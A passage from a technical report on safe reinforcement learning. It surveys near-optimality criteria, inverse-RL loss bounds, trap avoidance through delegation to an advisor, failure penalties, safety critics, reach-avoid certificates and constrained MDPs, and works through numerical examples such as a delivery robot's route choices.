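where σ is the largest standard deviation of the outcomes and τ is the size of the effects. The formula is the same, but τ has a different meaning in each case. For the optimal policy it is the *smallest* effect among all types. For an improving policy, it is enough that the reminder helps one type by τ and harms another by τ. With 100 types, σ = 1, α = 0.05 and effects of 0.5, the bound is about 265 observations. If a single type has an effect of only 0.05, the bound for the optimal policy rises to about 26,500, while the bound for an improving policy stays at 265. If some type has no effect at all, no finite amount of data is enough for the optimal policy, because nobody can distinguish a zero effect from a tiny one in either direction.

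This last result depends on demanding exact optimality. A tolerance of ε makes the problem finite again, since a wrong decision about a tiny effect loses almost no value. Bastani and colleagues also consider the easier question of whether any improving policy exists. Pooling weak evidence from many types can sometimes answer it when the data are too limited to show which types benefit. An operator could use the answer to decide whether to collect more data. Their results cover single decisions and not MDPs, where the effect of an action also depends on what the policy does next.

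### Bounding the loss when the reward is unknown

Sometimes engineers have no reward to compute V* from, only demonstrations by an expert. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer from these the reward the expert was pursuing. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the policy loss V* − V^π under such a reward. They suggest that a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients could keep asking for demonstrations until the bound is small enough.

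Many rewards can explain the same demonstrations, so the method works with a probability distribution over them:

1. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, and that the expert usually, though not always, picks actions with high value.
2. It draws N reward functions from the distribution that these assumptions and the demonstrations imply.
3. For each one, it solves the MDP and calculates the loss of the policy under test.
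4. It sorts the N losses and reports one near the top of the list.

With 1,000 samples, the 950th smallest loss estimates the 0.95 quantile, the level that the loss stays below with probability 0.95. To be 95% confident of not underestimating this quantile, the method reports the 961st smallest loss. The quantile level reflects uncertainty about what the expert wants, and only better demonstrations or assumptions can reduce that uncertainty. The 95% confidence covers only the error from drawing a finite number of samples, which more computing reduces. Brown and Niekum call the quantile level α and the confidence 1 − δ, but both letters have different meanings elsewhere in this report. The calculation treats the samples as independent, although the sampling method produces each one by modifying the last.

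They tested the bounds on 200 random grids of 81 cells with γ = 0.9, and compared them with a 2008 bound by Syed and Schapire that holds for the worst possible reward:

| Average bound on the loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 quantile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 quantile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 |

The true loss was below the 0.95 bound in 98% of cases and below the 0.99 bound in all of them. In these grids, the rewards of any two cells differ by at most 1, so no policy can lose more than 10. The older bound is still above 10 after nine demonstrations, which makes it uninformative, and it would take 23,146 demonstrations to lower it to 0.94.

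In a driving simulation, Brown and Niekum ranked three policies after one demonstration of safe driving. The first avoided other cars and kept to the right, the second ignored other cars, and the third tried to hit them. The 0.95 bounds on their losses were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, which is the right order. A worst-case bound, based on how often each policy collided or visited each lane, ranked the first policy last because the demonstrator had used all the lanes.

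The bounds rely on a correct estimate of the expert's skill. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time but the method assumed a near-perfect expert, the bounds were often below the true loss. They were accurate again when the method assumed a less skilled expert. So a hospital that overrates its demonstrators could approve a poor policy with apparently high confidence.

### Adding a constant or changing the units

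Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the loss V* − V^π by 10 but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. An expert's demonstrations therefore contain no information about the scale of the expert's reward, and a bound on the loss has no meaning until someone fixes that scale. Brown and Niekum fix it by requiring the absolute values of the feature weights to sum to 1.

The same problem affects any threshold of the form V* − ε if the units of the reward are arbitrary. One might try to avoid it with a fraction of the optimum, such as 0.8V*, but then adding a constant changes the result. For the delivery robot, both kinds of threshold give the same answer at first:

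| Change to every return | Values of Short, Medium and Long | Routes that reach 0.8V* | Routes that reach V* − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.5, 6.53, 5 | Short, Medium | Short, Medium |
| add 100 | 107.5, 106.53, 105 | all three | Short, Medium |
| subtract 10 | −2.5, −3.47, −5 | none | Short, Medium |
| multiply by 10 | 75, 65.3, 50 | Short, Medium | Short only |
| divide by 10 | 0.75, 0.653, 0.5 | Short, Medium | all three |

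None of these changes affects what the robot does or which route is best. After subtracting 10, even the optimal route fails to reach 80% of the optimum, because 0.8 × (−2.5) is −2, which is higher than −2.5. (The table adds the constant once per run. Adding it at every step can change which policy is best, because longer runs collect it more often.)

If the reward is in euros, anyone who converts it to cents can convert ε as well. For rewards without natural units, a normalised score is safer:

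(V^π − V₀)/(V* − V₀) ≥ κ

V₀ is the value of a fixed comparison policy worse than the optimum, and κ is a number between 0 and 1. A constant added to every value cancels in both differences, and a common scale factor cancels in the ratio. If V₀ is the value of staying in the dock, which has a return of 0, then Short scores 1, Medium 0.87 and Long 0.67. These scores stay the same under all the changes in the table.

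The comparison policy has to be chosen with care because it affects how close to optimal another policy appears. In some of their experiments, Laroche and colleagues place the old policies on a scale from a policy that picks actions uniformly at random to the optimum. On that scale, Long scores −1.16, because a random choice among the three routes has a value of 6.34. Adding a fourth route that always ends in a crash lowers the random policy's value to −5.24 and raises Long's score to 0.80, although Long itself has not changed.

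### Optimal and still unsafe

Even after normalising, a near-optimality criterion can never reject an optimal policy, and the optimal policy here is the Short route, which crashes most often.

The reward may be wrong, and the penalty for a crash may need to be larger than 40, but errors in the reward affect both sides of the inequality. Suppose the engineers forget to include crash damage, so that a crash returns 0 instead of −40. The values become 9.5 for Short, 6.93 for Medium and 5 for Long. With ε = 1, the threshold rises from 6.5 to 8.5, so Medium now fails and Short, the riskiest route, is the only acceptable one. With a fixed threshold of 6.5, Medium would still pass.

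The problem remains even if the reward is inferred from demonstrations. If none of the features records whether the robot has damaged something, no choice of weights can penalise the damage.

### The best policy among the safe ones

The natural fix is to state the safety limit separately and compare policies only with others that respect it, so that a policy doesn't fail for caution that the limit requires. If the crash probability may be at most 0.02, the best policy for the delivery robot mixes Short and Medium, as shown earlier, and its value, V*_safe, is 6.77. With ε = 0.5, Medium passes and Long fails. Short breaks the limit but has a value above the threshold, so the criterion must keep the limit as a second condition. If the robot may never crash, V*_safe falls to 5 and Long passes even with ε = 0.

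The optimum is also the hardest reference to compute. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) look for the best exploration policy among those that are δ-safe. A policy is δ-safe if, when the robot is recalled at a random time, some return policy brings it back to its starting state with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance and uncertainty about the terrain. Their δ = 0.98 corresponds to an allowed failure probability of 0.02.

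The return policy must be fixed in advance. Suppose the only way back from a valley is equally likely to be a northern or a western path, and the robot can't find out which without getting stuck. A way home exists, but the robot has only an even chance of choosing it, so it shouldn't enter.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. They first find the return policy with the best guaranteed chance of success from each state, and then the best exploration policy subject to a limit on the average of those chances. The resulting policy is always δ-safe but may explore less than δ-safety allows.

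A simulated rover explored a 2 km by 1 km map of Mars. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. With an ordinary exploration method, it soon got stuck in a crater and learned nothing more. Over 15,000 steps, that method reduced the uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 on an entropy scale. The safe method achieved 7,680 at δ = 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. At δ = 1, safe exploration was impossible. On this map, the safety constraint therefore more than doubled what the rover learned even at δ = 0.98, the strictest workable setting reported. The ordinary method's guarantees assume that the agent can reach every state from every other one, which is not true of a rover in a crater it cannot climb out of.

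### Mistakes that cannot be undone

V* also poses a difficulty unrelated to the reward, because it depends on the state at which it is evaluated. Once the rover is in the crater, no policy can do much, so V* there is low and doing almost nothing is close to optimal.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. An agent receives a reward of 1 each time it takes action A. If it ever takes action B, it falls into a trap, where every reward is 0 forever. With γ = 0.99, V* is 100 at the start and 0 in the trap. A policy that takes A ten times and then B has a value of 9.6 at the start, which is 90.4 below V*. Once the agent is in the trap, however, the policy's value equals V* because both are 0, so a monitor that compares the two at the current state would rate the policy as optimal.

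The two measurements are linked by an identity that Kosoy (2017) uses in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*:

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[Σ γᵗ (V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t))]

Q*(s, a) is the highest value still attainable after taking action a in state s, so each term is the value lost through one action. In the example, taking B once loses 100, or 90.4 after discounting over ten steps, and all the other terms are 0. The loss from the start adds up the losses from every action, while the loss from the current state leaves out those from actions already taken.

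Many guarantees in reinforcement learning compare a policy with the best that was still possible after its earlier actions. Some divide time into episodes and make this comparison in each one, taking as given how earlier episodes ended. Kosoy points out that an agent can fall into a trap and still do well by this measure, and that algorithms designed for this measure eventually enter every trap they encounter.

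*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents whose value, measured from the current situation, approaches V* in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep exploring, since it can never rule out that some untried course of action is better. The paper proves that, unless the environment offers near-maximal rewards forever, with probability 1 every event either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. The agent's own destruction is one such event, so the agent is either destroyed or eventually so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried.

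Measuring loss from the start counts the damage properly, but then no learning algorithm can guarantee a small loss. Consider a second version of Kosoy's example in which A and B swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which of the two environments it is in must still choose a first action, and each action is a trap in one of them. V* is 100 in both environments, but an agent must already know which action is the trap to be sure of achieving it.

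So the agent needs outside knowledge. In delegative reinforcement learning, it can hand any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. Kosoy assumes two things about the advisor:

- It never takes an action that destroys long-term value.
- In every state, it takes an optimal action with at least some small probability.

An advisor who picks at random among harmless actions meets both conditions, so delegating every action would be safe but could forgo most of the available reward. The algorithm does better by keeping a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It samples one hypothesis and follows the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is harmless and the algorithm takes it. Otherwise, it asks the advisor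 for help and learns from the response.

With H = 1/(1 − γ) as the effective length of the task, the total loss from the start grows no faster than H^(3/4), and the number of delegations scales as H^(1/4). If the task becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the average loss per step falls to a tenth, while delegations increase tenfold. The bound also grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. For 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, so unless the theorem's unspecified constant is small, the bound gives no useful guarantee for tasks shorter than about 10¹² steps. The bound matters because it shows that a small loss from the start is possible even when there are traps.

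*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of result to infinitely many states by letting the agent transfer what it learns between similar ones. Both the total loss and the number of requests for help grow more slowly than the length of the task. Cohen and colleagues use a lower reference, the policy of a mentor who already does the job, which is much like the policy now in use. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to the mentor. Its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

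All three approaches leave part of the safety problem to the person helping. Kosoy called the conditions on the advisor unrealistic for humans, since they assume the advisor can already avoid any catastrophe. A warehouse worker can probably keep a delivery robot off a loading ramp, but if no person has done a task before, there may be nobody who knows where the traps are.

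## Using a value function to tell safe states from unsafe ones

In Kosoy's trap example, the optimal value V* drops from 100 to 0 when the agent enters the trap. Comparing a policy's value with V* at the current state misses this loss because V* has already fallen, but comparing V* before and after the move shows it. Any threshold on V* between 0 and 100 separates the trap from the safe state. In larger problems, an unsafe state may have a high value or a safe state a low one, so a value threshold separates them only under certain conditions.

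### Making failure expensive enough

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, worked out such conditions for deterministic systems, in which each action has only one possible outcome. They define the viability kernel as the set of states from which some policy avoids failure forever. From any state outside the kernel, such as that of the speeding car one metre from a wall, the agent eventually fails whatever it does. The minimal failure probability is therefore 0 inside the kernel and 1 outside it.

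Engineers usually know which states are failures, but not which states are doomed. A common shortcut is to subtract a large penalty D from the reward when the agent fails, and hope that the optimal policy then avoids doomed states too. Massiani and colleagues prove that this works if every run from a doomed state fails within some fixed number of steps, H. In that case, there is a finite D* such that, for any penalty above D*, every optimal policy avoids failure from every state in the kernel. These policies also get as much reward as any policy that never fails, so in theory an unnecessarily large penalty does no harm.

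The proof compares actions that stay in the kernel with actions that leave it. Leaving is never optimal if

r_out + γ × (highest value of a doomed state) < r_in + γ × (lowest value of a state in the kernel)

Here r_out is the highest reward for an action that leads outside the kernel, and r_in is the lowest reward for an action that leads into it or stays there. Raising D doesn't lower the right-hand side below a fixed level, because an agent that stays in the kernel never pays the penalty. On the left-hand side, an agent in a doomed state collects at most some reward r_U per step and pays D after at most H steps. Its value is at most

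r_U(1 − γ^(H+1))/(1 − γ) − γ^H D

and this falls without limit as D grows. Solving the inequality for D gives

D* = [r_U(1 − γ^(H+1))/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_low] / γ^H

where V_low is the lowest value that safe policies can achieve from a state in the kernel.

Because the formula divides by γ^H, slow failures need much larger penalties. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 12.7 is enough when doomed runs fail within 10 steps. For 100 steps the formula gives 177, and for 500 steps about 15,300. Very large penalties can make learning unstable or discourage exploration, so Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earliest sign of failure. In one of their examples, a robot stands on a shelf and a badly designed reward function rewards falling. The penalty for hitting the ground must exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time, but 295 if it lasts five. Penalising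 the robot as it leaves the shelf would avoid this delay.

The required penalty also depends on the reward. In a simulation of a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, any penalty above zero was enough when the satellite earned a reward only for being at rest at the target position. Rewarding every state near the target height, regardless of speed, also rewarded some doomed states and raised the required penalty to 111. A third version, which subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, lowered the value of some safe states and required a penalty of 136.

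With a large enough penalty, every state in the kernel has a higher value than every doomed state, and any threshold between the two groups' values identifies the kernel exactly. But engineers need to know where that gap is to choose a threshold. If the penalty is the only reward, a threshold of 0 works. For the satellite with the speed charge, the threshold had to lie between −4.54 and −4.53. A threshold of 0 would have selected only part of the kernel, and the satellite might have been unable to stay in that part.

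Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a threshold that is easier to find. They charge the agent C at every step after a failure, for ever, which is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ). If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, their condition is

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

For the same rewards as before, with γ = 0.99 and H = 10, this gives a total penalty of about 10.6. Every action that leads to a doomed state then has a value below r_min/(1 − γ), the least an agent can receive by staying safe forever. So any action whose value is at least r_min/(1 − γ) must be safe.

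This test still works with an imperfect model, as long as the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the real one. The agent assumes the worst state in each set, so its estimate of an action's value is never higher than the true value. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the true value does too. In their experiments, however, Thomas, Luo and Ma averaged over several learned models because the worst case was too cautious, which gives up the guarantee. On four simulated walking and running robots, their method had returns similar to or better than those of model-free methods, with a fraction of the safety violations, but it did not eliminate them.

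### When every action carries some risk

With random disturbances, there may be no state from which the agent is certain to avoid failure. Massiani and colleagues expect their results to extend to random systems where such states exist, but they show that a penalty alone is unsuitable for enforcing a limit between 0 and 1 on the probability of failure. For the delivery robot with a crash limit of 0.02, the best policy mixes the Short and Medium routes. The only extra crash penalty that makes this mixture optimal is 24.25, but at that penalty always taking Short is equally good. The same problem arises with Lagrange multipliers, which act as penalties in constrained MDPs.

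A penalty may still separate low-risk actions from high-risk ones. In an appendix, Thomas, Luo and Ma define μ*(s, a) as the lowest probability of ever failing that any policy attains after taking action a in state s. This is the minimal failure probability for an action instead of a state. They call the action

- p-safe if μ*(s, a) < p
- p-irrecoverable if μ*(s, a) ≥ p

They also assume that bad actions lead to failure quickly. After any p-irrecoverable action, the agent must fail within H steps with probability at least q, whatever it does next.

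The derivation bounds the value of each kind of action. For a p-irrecoverable action, the best case is that the agent fails with probability exactly q, as late as step H, and otherwise collects r_max for ever. If C is large enough for a run that fails by step H to have a negative return, the value times (1 − γ) is at most

r_max(1 − qγ^H) − qγ^H C

For a p-safe action, the worst case is an immediate failure with probability p and otherwise r_min for ever. The value times (1 − γ) is then at least

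(1 − p)r_min − pC

The p-safe action has the higher value if the second expression exceeds the first, which requires

C(qγ^H − p) > r_max(1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p)r_min

If qγ^H is greater than p, dividing by the bracket gives the required penalty. A further condition in the appendix covers failed runs that still have positive returns. If qγ^H is less than p, raising C makes the inequality harder to satisfy, because the possible penalty after a p-safe action grows faster than the guaranteed penalty after an irrecoverable one.

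The appendix also states that q can't exceed p, which would make the bracket negative in every case. An action whose failure probability is exactly p can't be more likely than p to fail within H steps. The derivation therefore requires a gap, with every action's failure probability either clearly below p or clearly above it. Suppose good actions have a risk below 0.01 and bad ones fail within 10 steps with probability at least 0.5. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 1.24, a total penalty of 124. If the bad actions fail with probability only 0.02, the total rises to about 12,100. If those actions can also take up to 100 steps to fail, the argument gives no sufficient penalty.

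Even when the condition holds, a policy that takes only p-safe actions can have a failure probability far above p. The definition assumes that the agent follows the safest policy afterward, but the agent may do something else. Suppose a robot can return to a safe dock at any time, but keeps choosing an action with a 0.9% risk of an immediate crash. Each choice is p-safe for p = 0.01, yet the robot crashes in about 60% of 100-step runs. A guarantee for the whole run has to be based on the policy the agent will actually follow.

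### From a cost level to a failure probability

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) uses the expected cost of a particular policy to identify safe states. Suppose the cost is never negative and is at least ĉ in every unsafe state. Let J(x) be the policy's expected total discounted cost from state x. Every unsafe state has J(x) ≥ ĉ, so a state with J(x) < ĉ must currently be safe. But a low J(x) doesn't guarantee that the next states will be safe. If the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, a limit on J bounds only a discounted probability of failure.

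Curi and colleagues therefore add a drift condition. From every safe state, the expected cost level must fall at the next step, and fall by more when the current level is higher. They then divide the safe states into nested levels, bound the probability of moving from each level to the others, and combine these bounds over K steps. This gives an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set at any point in the run. The bound is tighter when the expected level after the next step is further below the safety threshold.

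Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a simpler formula by replacing the expected cost level with one that gives extra weight to bad outcomes:

R_β[J] = (1/β) ln E[exp(βJ)]

For β near 0 this is close to the ordinary average, and as β grows it approaches the worst case. Let ξ̄ be a level such that every state with J(x) ≤ ξ̄ is safe. If the policy ensures that R_β[J(x′)] ≤ ξ for the next state x′, from every state at or below ξ̄, and ξ is less than ξ̄, then the policy is δ-safe with

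δ = exp(−β(ξ̄ − ξ))

The proof uses the quantity exp(β(J(x′) − ξ̄)), which is never negative and is greater than 1 whenever J(x′) exceeds ξ̄. Its average is therefore at least the probability that J(x′) exceeds ξ̄. By the definition of R_β, that average equals exp(β(R_β[J(x′)] − ξ̄)), which is at most δ.

With β = 1, a margin ξ̄ − ξ of 4.6 gives δ = 0.01, and doubling the margin gives δ = 0.0001. But Lederer and colleagues define δ as the probability that a state in the set leads to one outside it in a single step. Over K steps, they guarantee safety only with probability (1 − δ)^K, so a safety probability of 0.99 over 100 steps requires δ = 0.0001.

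Raising β lowers δ only up to a point, because it also raises R_β[J(x′)] and shrinks the margin below ξ̄. Suppose the next cost level is normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and ξ̄ is 13. At β = 1, R_β is 10.5 and δ is 0.08. At β = 3, R_β is 11.5 and δ falls to its minimum of 0.011. At β = 6, R_β reaches 13 and no margin is left. The true probability of exceeding 13 is about 0.0013, so even the smallest δ overstates it about eightfold.

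Lederer and colleagues tested the condition on a simulated running robot of uncertain weight, with a speed limit that conflicted with its reward for running fast. They used the condition to adjust unsafe actions during the run. Raising β or lowering ξ reduced the number of violations and the average reward, as the theory predicts. The experiment does not test the formula for δ, because each setting had only three runs of 100 steps and the program enforced the speed limit as a penalty rather than a strict rule.

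### Learned safety critics

A safety critic is a second value function, usually a neural network, that estimates the probability of future failure instead of future reward. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one with the recursion

Q_safe(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure state, otherwise γ_safe × E[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and γ_safe is a separate discount factor for failures. The agent rejects any action with an estimate above a cutoff ε and chooses among the rest. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

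The critic needs examples of failure to learn from, so training starts on an easier task where failures do little harm, such as one in simulation or with a slow-moving robot. The agent then learns the real task with the critic in place. Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic on runs in which the cutoff already restricts the agent's actions. If the runs came from an early, unsafe policy, the critic would rate even safe actions as dangerous because unsafe ones followed them.

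Their theorem states that every policy the agent tries while learning the new task respects the cutoff, so that its discounted failure probability is at most ε. It relies on four assumptions:

- The critic's estimate is exact for every state and action the agent has experienced.
- Any action that can lead directly to a failure state does so with a probability above ε.
- The first task covers all the states and actions that come up in the second.
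- Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.

The second assumption rules out rare accidents, which are often the main concern. With ε = 0.05, it excludes any action with a 1% chance of an immediate crash. The fourth assumption requires only that the agent *can* reach another safe state. It would hold even on an icy road where every action has a 50% chance of ending in a crash, which is above any reasonable risk cutoff.

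If the estimates are wrong, the cutoff no longer limits the risk. Overestimates make the agent reject useful actions, and underestimates let it take dangerous ones. Underestimates do more damage than their frequency suggests, because the agent looks for high rewards among the actions that pass and may favour those whose risk the critic underestimates. The same selection effect arises when engineers test many policies on one dataset. A new task can also take the agent into states unlike any in the training data, a problem Srinivasan and colleagues leave for future work.

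In simulations, the critic reduced failures but did not eliminate them. An agent that had to cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits, or walk around them, fell into the lava in about 1% of runs while learning. A four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell about 5% of the time, and about three times as often without a critic. A robot hand learning to rotate a cube dropped it less often than with any other method, but an unconstrained agent learned to rotate it better. Lowering the cutoff ε from 0.2 to 0.05 had the intended effect of making the agent in the lava task walk around the pits instead of taking the bridge.

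### How discounting hides late failures

Even an exact critic doesn't report the true failure probability if γ_safe is below 1. A failure t steps ahead counts only γ_safe^t as much as an immediate one. The table shows how much a certain failure contributes to the estimate:

| Step at which the agent is certain to fail | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
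| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

At γ = 0.99, a policy that always crashes at step 500 passes a cutoff of 1%. A policy with a one in 10,000 risk of failure at every step also passes, although it fails in 63% of runs of 10,000 steps. The discounted figure is the probability of failure in a run that may stop at random after each step, as Paternain and colleagues interpret it. Such runs last 100 steps on average, and few reach step 500.

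The discount factors used for safety critics can be much lower than this. When Thomas, Luo and Ma compared their method with several that use critics, they tuned the critics' settings for each robot. For a one-legged hopping robot, they arrived at a discount factor of 0.6 and a cutoff of 0.3. By the recursion above, certain failure scores 0.36 if it is two steps ahead and 0.22 if it is three. An exact critic with these settings would accept an action that was sure to make the robot fall three steps later. Such a critic may still be useful if the robot can recover in the last two steps, but the cutoff of 0.3 does not measure how often the robot falls.

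In runs of at most N steps, discounting weights each failure by at least γ^N, so the true failure probability is at most the discounted one divided by γ^N. At γ = 0.99, this correction multiplies the estimate by 2.7 for 100 steps and by 152 for 500. To guarantee a failure probability of 1% over 500 steps, the critic's estimate would have to be below 0.007%, and few neural networks are that accurate. Setting γ to 1 removes the bias but makes learning harder. For example, if an agent can stay in one state forever, the recursion for that state only requires its estimate to equal itself, so any number is a solution.

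### Certifying success instead of failure

Discounting makes any probability look smaller than it is, which is dangerous when estimating the chance of failure but merely cautious when estimating the chance of success. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, use this cautious estimate of success in tasks where an agent must reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. They aim to minimise the expected cost while succeeding with probability at least p. They define a reach-avoid probability certificate as any function that never exceeds the policy's true probability of success.

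The simplest certificate is 1 at the target, 0 in unsafe states, and γ times its own expected next value everywhere else. It equals the discounted probability of success, so it is always a valid lower bound. If the true probability is above p, some γ below 1 brings the certificate up to p as well. However, an agent that has never reached the target gets no information from it about which way to go. Pan and colleagues therefore use a different equation:

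V(x) = max{h(x), min{g(x), γE[V(x′)]}}

Here h(x) is M in unsafe states and −M elsewhere, for some positive number M. The function g(x) is −M at the target and positive elsewhere, and it can vary with the agent's distance from the target to guide learning. They prove that whenever V(x) is negative,

Pr(the agent reaches the target safely from x) ≥ −V(x)/M

Suppose the next step reaches the target with probability 0.9 and an unsafe state with probability 0.1. At γ = 0.99, V(x) is 0.99 × (−0.9M + 0.1M), so the certificate is 0.79. The simpler certificate would be 0.89. The new equation gives a more conservative certificate because it subtracts the probability of reaching an unsafe state from the probability of reaching the target.

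Long tasks weaken the certificate, just as they make failures harder to detect with a critic. If an agent is certain to reach its target at step 500, the certificate at γ = 0.99 is 0.7%, which is valid but useless. Certifying a 99% success probability for such a task would require a γ of at least 0.99998. To compensate, Pan and colleagues divide the certificate by an estimate of the average of γ^T over successful runs, where T is the step at which the agent reaches the target. In a small grid world, the result was much closer to the true probability. They use this corrected version in training, but acknowledge that it is no longer a certified bound. Even the original certificate holds only for the exact solution of the equation, and their program learns an approximate one.

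The experiments therefore show how well the method trains policies, not how tight the certificate is. All the main tests used p = 0.5. With the same amount of training, the share of runs that reached the target safely was much higher with the new equation than with the simpler one:

| Simulated task | Simpler equation | New equation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner with random disturbances | 44% | 80% |
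| One-legged hopper with random disturbances | 32% | 94% |
| Moving a point to a goal | 45% | 78% |
| Flying a fixed-wing aircraft | 47% | 88% |

An earlier method designed for deterministic tasks reached the target in 62% of runs on the point task and 74% on the aircraft task. On the two tasks with disturbances, the new method also had lower costs and higher success rates than every method it was compared with.

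The success rates were far above the required 50%, partly because training keeps raising the probability of success after reaching the limit. On the hopper task, settings of p from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost, while settings from 0.8 to 1 raised the cost sharply for little gain. In practice, p worked more like a tuning parameter than a limit that the policy just meets. The 6% to 22% of runs that failed include both runs that never reached the goal and runs that entered an unsafe state, so this range isn't a crash rate. To certify a crash rate, engineers would still have to count crashes in fresh runs of the finished policy.

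## How the criteria relate to constrained Markov decision processes

Most algorithms for safe reinforcement learning solve a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. This is an MDP in which each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost of a run must stay within a limit. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference. If V_c^π is the expected total cost under policy π and ξ is the limit, the problem is to find

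max over π of V^π, subject to V_c^π ≤ ξ

A CMDP limits the average cost of a run, while the criteria for bad states and low returns limit a probability. If a run has a cost of 1 when it fails and 0 otherwise, the average cost equals the failure probability, so the two kinds of limit are equivalent. The delivery robot's crash limit has this form. When a single run can incur a cost several times, the average cost differs from the failure probability.

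### Turning the limit into a price

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to charge the agent for its costs. For a price λ ≥ 0, called a Lagrange multiplier, define

L(π, λ) = V^π − λ(V_c^π − ξ)

For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary MDP problem with reward r − λc in place of r, so standard algorithms apply. The maximum, d(λ), is an upper bound on the value of any policy that respects the limit, because such a policy has V_c^π ≤ ξ and its L is therefore at least its value. The best λ is the one that gives the lowest bound.

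For the delivery robot with a crash limit of 0.02, L depends on the route as follows:

- Short: 7.5 − 0.03λ
- Medium: 6.53 + 0.01λ
- Long: 5 + 0.02λ

The bound d(λ) is the largest of the three. It falls along Short's line until λ = 24.25, where Short's and Medium's lines cross at 6.77, and then rises. So no policy within the limit has a value above 6.77. The earlier mixture, with Short in a quarter of runs and Medium in the rest, meets the limit and has a value of 6.77, so it is optimal.

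The multiplier is also the rate at which the best value rises as the crash limit is raised. Raising the limit from 0.02 to 0.03 would add 24.25 × 0.01, or about 0.24, to the best value. When the limit is below 0.01, the multiplier is 153, so raising the limit adds value about six times as fast.

An agent that doesn't know the MDP has to search for the right multiplier. Paternain and colleagues start at zero and alternate between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

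λ ← max{0, λ + η(V_c^π − ξ)}

The Lagrange multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The lowest upper bound provably equals the best achievable value if rewards are bounded and some policy's cost is strictly below the limit. The proof uses the fact that mixing two policies mixes their values and costs in the same proportions. For neural networks, which can only approximate an arbitrary policy, the shortfall is at most proportional to the approximation error.

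They tested the method on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding each of five obstacles with probability 0.999. The multipliers ranged from 1.13 for an obstacle that was easy to go around to 2.84 for one close to the goal. With a fixed penalty of 1.13 for every obstacle, the agent missed the safety target. With a fixed penalty of 2.84, it met the target but collected less reward.

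### Why an average cost can hide the failure rate

Suppose the cost in a CMDP is the number of unsafe steps. A policy that takes ten unsafe steps in 1% of runs and a policy that takes one in 10% of runs both have an average cost of 0.1 per run. They are equally safe by the CMDP's constraint, although the second fails ten times as often. Chen and colleagues point out that a policy can even commit a violation in every run and still satisfy the constraint, as long as the total amount of violation stays within the limit.

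The two quantities still constrain each other. If N is the number of unsafe steps in a run of n steps, then

Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] ≤ n × Pr(N ≥ 1)

The left-hand inequality holds because every failed run adds at least 1 to the count. This is the union bound, since E[N] is the sum of the probabilities of being unsafe at each step. The right-hand inequality holds because no failed run can add more than n. A tight enough limit on expected cost therefore guarantees a limit on the failure probability, but a policy can meet the failure limit and still exceed the cost limit.

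Paternain and colleagues use the left-hand inequality to turn a failure limit into a CMDP. They require the average fraction of safe steps to be at least 1 − δ/n. For 100 steps and δ = 0.05, this minimum is 0.9995, so the expected number of unsafe steps is at most 0.05. Any policy that meets this requirement fails in at most 5% of runs.

The longer failures last, the more the conversion tightens the limit on failure probability. If a failed run contains m unsafe steps on average, the requirement lowers the allowed failure probability from δ to δ/m, which changes nothing when m = 1. But a delivery robot that crashes stays crashed for the rest of the run. If its runs last 100 steps and crashes happen halfway through on average, then m is about 50, and a crash limit of 0.02 falls to 0.0004. The best policy under that limit takes the Medium route in 4% of runs and the Long route otherwise, for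 a value of 5.06 instead of 6.77.

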